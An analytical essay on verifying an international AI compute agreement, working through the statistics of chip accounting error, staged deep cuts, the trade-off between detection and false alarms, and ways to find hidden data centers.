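Growth could also be faster. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown by an average factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the last figure would be about 7 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, used about 615,000 H100e, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million. An account with a 1 percent error could have missed a secret project nearly as large as SpaceXAI in 2025. In 2026, the same percentage error could miss one as large as DeepMind was in 2025. Epoch AI notes that 1 million H100e could support dozens of GPT-4-scale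 training runs at once.

To keep a diversion of 660,000 detectable, the accountant would have to cut the error from 1 percent to 0.4 percent in 2026 and 0.15 percent in 2027.

Better software makes the job even harder. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch for shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the smallest hidden cluster that mattered at the end of 2025 had 100,000 H100e. Two years later, a cluster of 11,000 could do the same work. With 130 million H100e in the world by then, the tolerable error would have fallen from 0.15 percent to less than 0.003 percent.

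A treaty might slow both trends. Scher and colleagues would let the governing countries cap chip production, and they want to restrict research into better training methods partly because those methods undermine chip monitoring. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would not slow the trends in these ways.

### Deep cuts in the number of chips

Two governments could also agree to destroy most of their chips. An optimist would expect each side's intelligence agencies to estimate the other's stock to within about 5 percent, which would be enough for a simple agreement. Governments probably won't start hiding chips until late, so ordinary sales and shipping records will exist for most chips. A government that wants a deal also has a reason to show what it owns.

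A skeptic could reply that two published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by 50 percent, and that intelligence agencies may do no better than independent researchers over the next few years. China might reasonably distrust American companies' production records, and Washington might distrust Chinese ones. Negotiators in a hurry would have little time to settle these doubts.

The skeptic's stronger point is that 5 percent means something different when the cut is deep. Suppose a country has 100 chips and the other side knows of 95. They agree to destroy 90 percent. The country destroys 90 percent of the 95 and keeps 9.5, plus the 5 that nobody counted, so it has 14.5 chips left instead of 10. That is 45 percent more than intended. (Simply adding 5 to 10 gives 50 percent, which is correct only if the agreement lets each side keep a fixed 10 chips.) With other cuts and the same 5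 percent undercount, the results are:

| Planned cut | Should remain | Actually remains | Excess | Largest undercount that keeps the excess to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 14.5 | 45% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 5.95 | 495% | 0.1% |

So the optimist is right about modest cuts, and the skeptic is right about deep ones.

The same percentage error also gives far more extra chips to the country with the larger stock. If the United States holds about 72 percent of the 20 million H100e, a 90 percent cut should leave it with 1.4 million, and a 5 percent undercount would give it nearly 650,000 extra. China, with about 1.8 million, would be allowed to keep 180,000, and the same undercount would give it 81,000 extra. The extra American chips would be more than three times the number China was allowed to keep. Beijing therefore has more to fear from a 5 percent error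 in the American count than Washington has from one in the Chinese count, although the public figures for China are much less certain. An error of 5 percent either way on China's stock is a range of 180,000, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is about seven times as wide.

An estimate that is too high makes an honest declaration look like concealment. If a country has 100 chips and the other side believes it has 105, the country cannot account for the other five because they never existed.

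Cutting in stages would help with both problems. After a first cut of 50 percent, an undercount of 5 percent leaves an excess of only 5 percent. Inspectors could compare the identifiers of the destroyed chips with factory records to find which chips were still missing, then use the better count for the next cut. The parties could make the deepest cut conditional on an undercount of no more than 1 percent.

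### Smaller books

The simplest way to tolerate a larger percentage error is to close the books for a smaller area. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e is a small part of the world's stock but a large part of most companies':

| Area | Stock (H100e) | Largest σ that reveals 100,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million | 0.15% |
| United States | 14.4 million | 0.2% |
| Google | 5 million | 0.6% |
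| China | 1.8 million | 1.7% |
| A large cloud company | 500,000 | 6% |

A diverter could take a few chips from many companies instead of 100,000 from one. Separate accounts also help detect this, because their errors partly cancel when added together. Suppose inspectors divide the 20 million chips into 200 accounts of 100,000, each with a σ of 1 percent, or 1,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the σ of the sum is 1,000 × √200, or about 14,000, compared with 200,000 for a single worldwide account with the same percentage error. The smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect across all 200 accounts would fall from 658,000 chips to about 46,500.

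Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so accounting for their chips is easy to organize. The rest belongs to many smaller owners, whose accounts are slow to set up and cost more per chip. Most of the known smuggling cases happened among these smaller owners.

Identifiers reduce the error further because they show which chips are missing. Suppose a cloud company starts the quarter with 400,000 chips, receives 100,000 and scraps 3,000. It should have 497,000 at the end. An inspector could check this in two ways, with these typical errors:

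| Line | Estimated from spending, failure rates and electricity use | Counted from invoices, certificates and racks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 400,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Received, 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Scrapped, 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Present at the end, 497,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| **Combined σ** | **8,200** | **650** |
| **Smallest diversion reliably revealed** | **27,000** | **2,100** |

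With these estimates, which are optimistic for an outsider, a theft of 20,000 chips would go undetected almost a quarter of the time. Counting the chips reduces the number that could be stolen without detection to 2,100, less than half a percent of the stock.

Suppose the inspector also matches the identifiers. Hundreds won't match at first, and the company spends a week explaining them with repair tickets and corrected entries. In an ordinary quarter, perhaps six servers remain unexplained afterward. If these cases occur independently, their number varies by about two and a half servers from quarter to quarter. The inspector could then reliably notice about eight missing servers beyond the usual six, or 64 chips. That is fewer than the 130 H100s that could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 90 days, and neither of the other methods can detect a loss nearly that small. This method still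 requires the vendors to confirm the deliveries.

### Closing the books more often

Closing the books more often limits the error that builds up in records of chip movements. Suppose the errors in a company's delivery records have a σ of 1,000 chips each quarter and are independent. An inspector who closes the books every quarter can reliably detect a loss of 3,290 chips or more. An inspector who closes them once a year faces a σ of 2,000, can reliably detect only losses of 6,580 or more, and may learn of a theft almost a year after it happened. Frequent closing does much less to reduce the error in counting the chips in the racks, which is the same at every count.

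The delay between accounts may matter more than the error in them. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^27 operations in 117 days, so a quarterly account could reveal the theft before the run ended, while a yearly one might not. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete seven runs of 10^24 operations between two quarterly updates. To enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors would need a nearly continuous record, in which companies report each transfer as it happens and the chips respond to location checks every day.

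### Errors that don't average out

These gains depend on the errors being independent, and many aren't. Suppose all 200 accounts use the same form, which leaves out chips held in repair depots. If these chips are 1 percent of the stock, every account is wrong in the same direction, and the errors add up to a gap of 200,000, just as in the single worldwide account. Closing the books twice as often would not reduce this gap.

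Public estimates of who owns which chips share errors across companies. Epoch AI calculates each company's stock partly by multiplying an estimate of all Nvidia chips by the company's share of them, so if the estimate of the total is too high, the figures for all Nvidia's customers are too high. Epoch AI therefore warns against comparing two companies' uncertainty ranges as though they were independent, because the ranges can overlap even when it is implausible that the company with the lower estimate has more chips.

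An accountant can find a shared error only by comparing the total with a source that doesn't share it. The accountant can check the factory's output against the memory makers' deliveries, and the form against a full count of a few sites, including the depots. If those sites hold 1 percent more chips than the form allows for, the inspector can correct all 200 accounts.

Someone hiding a diversion can keep it small enough to pass as accounting error. A thief who knows that σ is 1,000 can take 1,000 chips from a site and have about a three in four chance of avoiding the alarm. If the thief does this at all 200 sites, the theft shows up in the sum of the accounts, because 200,000 missing chips are 14 times the σ of the sum. But a thief who can also falsify the records leaves no gap in the accounts. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to tell from noise when checks rely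 on random sampling and approximation, and that a cheat will look for the weakest check or combine small violations across several. They suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a party can't commit a large violation in many small, deniable steps.

### What a false alarm costs

More accounts and more frequent closings produce more false alarms. Closing 200 accounts four times a year makes 800 tests, and a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms a year. If eight of those tests covered a real diversion and nearly all eight raised an alarm, only about one alarm in six would be real. Investigators used to false alarms would then be likely to dismiss a real one as another clerical error.

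Inspectors can have far fewer false alarms with a modest loss of sensitivity. Raising the alarm threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.02σ reduces the expected false alarms from the 800 tests from 40 a year to one. The smallest diversion they can reliably detect rises by about 40 percent, from 3.29σ to 4.67σ. At a site with a σ of 1,000 chips, that is an increase from 3,290 chips to 4,670. An inspector who closes many accounts should use the higher threshold, and use the sum of the accounts to look for diversion spread across several sites.

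The cost of each alarm depends on what happens next. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for ambiguous findings:

- The inspector asks for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides, as some arms control agreements have done.
- The inspector looks harder at the suspicious site, for example by sampling more of its chips. The IAEA may ask a nuclear plant to take its inventory again, which is slow and expensive.
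- The owner allows more intrusive checks than the agreement normally requires, and may have to reveal code or other secrets.
- In an extreme case, the owner switches off some or all of its chips until the investigation ends.

Answering a request for an explanation may take a clerk a few hours. At $2 an hour for each H100, switching off a cluster of 100,000 would cost $4.8 million a day. If all 40 false alarms led to a ten-day shutdown of a cluster that size, the owners would lose about $1.9 billion a year. The agreement should therefore specify in advance how much evidence each step requires, and a gap in the totals should probably never be enough on its own for a shutdown.

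Access also gives away secrets, as Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, illustrates with the history of nuclear test bans. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to accept three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit suspicious sites, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), each number was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, not a figure from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

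Daley expects the same disagreement over AI, and thinks it could reinforce itself. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home cite this doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access. Chip records would give both sides more to argue over. An inspector who follows a country's chips from quarter to quarter learns how quickly it can install new ones and how often its data centers fail.

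The 3.29σ rule can make the argument over acceptable doubt more concrete, but it can't settle it, because its 95 percent detection probability and 5 percent false alarm rate are choices. If the parties agree beforehand on the size of the hidden cluster that matters, the detection probability and the number of false alarms they will tolerate, they can calculate the required σ. An opponent who wants a stricter standard then has to say which of the three should change. Daley suggests something similar for tests of monitoring methods, with agreed threats, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty, but warns that parties who don't trust the panel running the tests won't accept its results.

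### Finding the sites that accounting misses

Any account will have a margin of error, and inspectors have to look for chips hidden within it in other ways. The July 2026 paper *How to Catch a GPU* examines which part of an agreement would fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden sites. Finding hidden sites is the one that fails. The other two get more expensive as violations get smaller, but they still work because each chip is already being watched.

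The reason is mostly cooling. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, usually with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square meters, and very few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have, are enough for 1,000 H100s. A 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning can hold 100 H100s.

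The evidence for a detection limit at 10 megawatts is thin, because it comes from one open-source program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. As the paper acknowledges, this shows that detection is possible at the larger size but not where it becomes impossible. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

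Unlike the program, they would also face owners who are trying to hide. The paper concludes that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out if the owner takes trouble to conceal them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Electricity records are of limited help because a steady load of 10 megawatts stands out from most customers, but not from aluminum smelters, chip factories or cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines. An owner can also generate power on site. Aircraft can take closer pictures than satellites, but a government that wants to hide a site can close its airspace.

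The main reason to count chips instead of looking for buildings is that dividing stolen chips among many sites doesn't reduce the shortfall. If someone divided 100,000 stolen H100s among 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, satellites might find none of the sites, but the account would still be short by 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart add that training methods are improving at using many separate data centers as one, so a violator may not need a large building at all. They also argue that chips are closer than buildings to the activity that an agreement would limit. They would still monitor data centers, but expect to rely more on the chips.

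Accounting also sets an upper limit on how many chips searchers could have missed. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a rough limit of about a million H100e, a guess at how many of the chips that Epoch AI can't trace to a named company would remain untraced after a closer look. An account with a σ of 30,000 that showed no gap would lower this limit to about 100,000. If inspectors also tracked all new chips, they would need to search only for chips already hidden when the agreement began.

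People are probably the best remaining source of evidence about hidden data centers. Such a site needs builders, electricians, equipment suppliers, and someone to approve invoices. Baker and colleagues list these among the employees who could report an undeclared site, and propose a way to protect them. Companies would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, and every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could tell from its length who had talked.

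Combining methods helps a lot if they fail for different reasons. If accounting, satellites and informants would each find a hidden site half the time, and their failures were unrelated, the site would escape all three one time in eight. A determined government could make the methods fail together, for example by using chips from its own unreported factory, housing them in small sites on military bases and staffing the sites with people chosen for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work against such a government.
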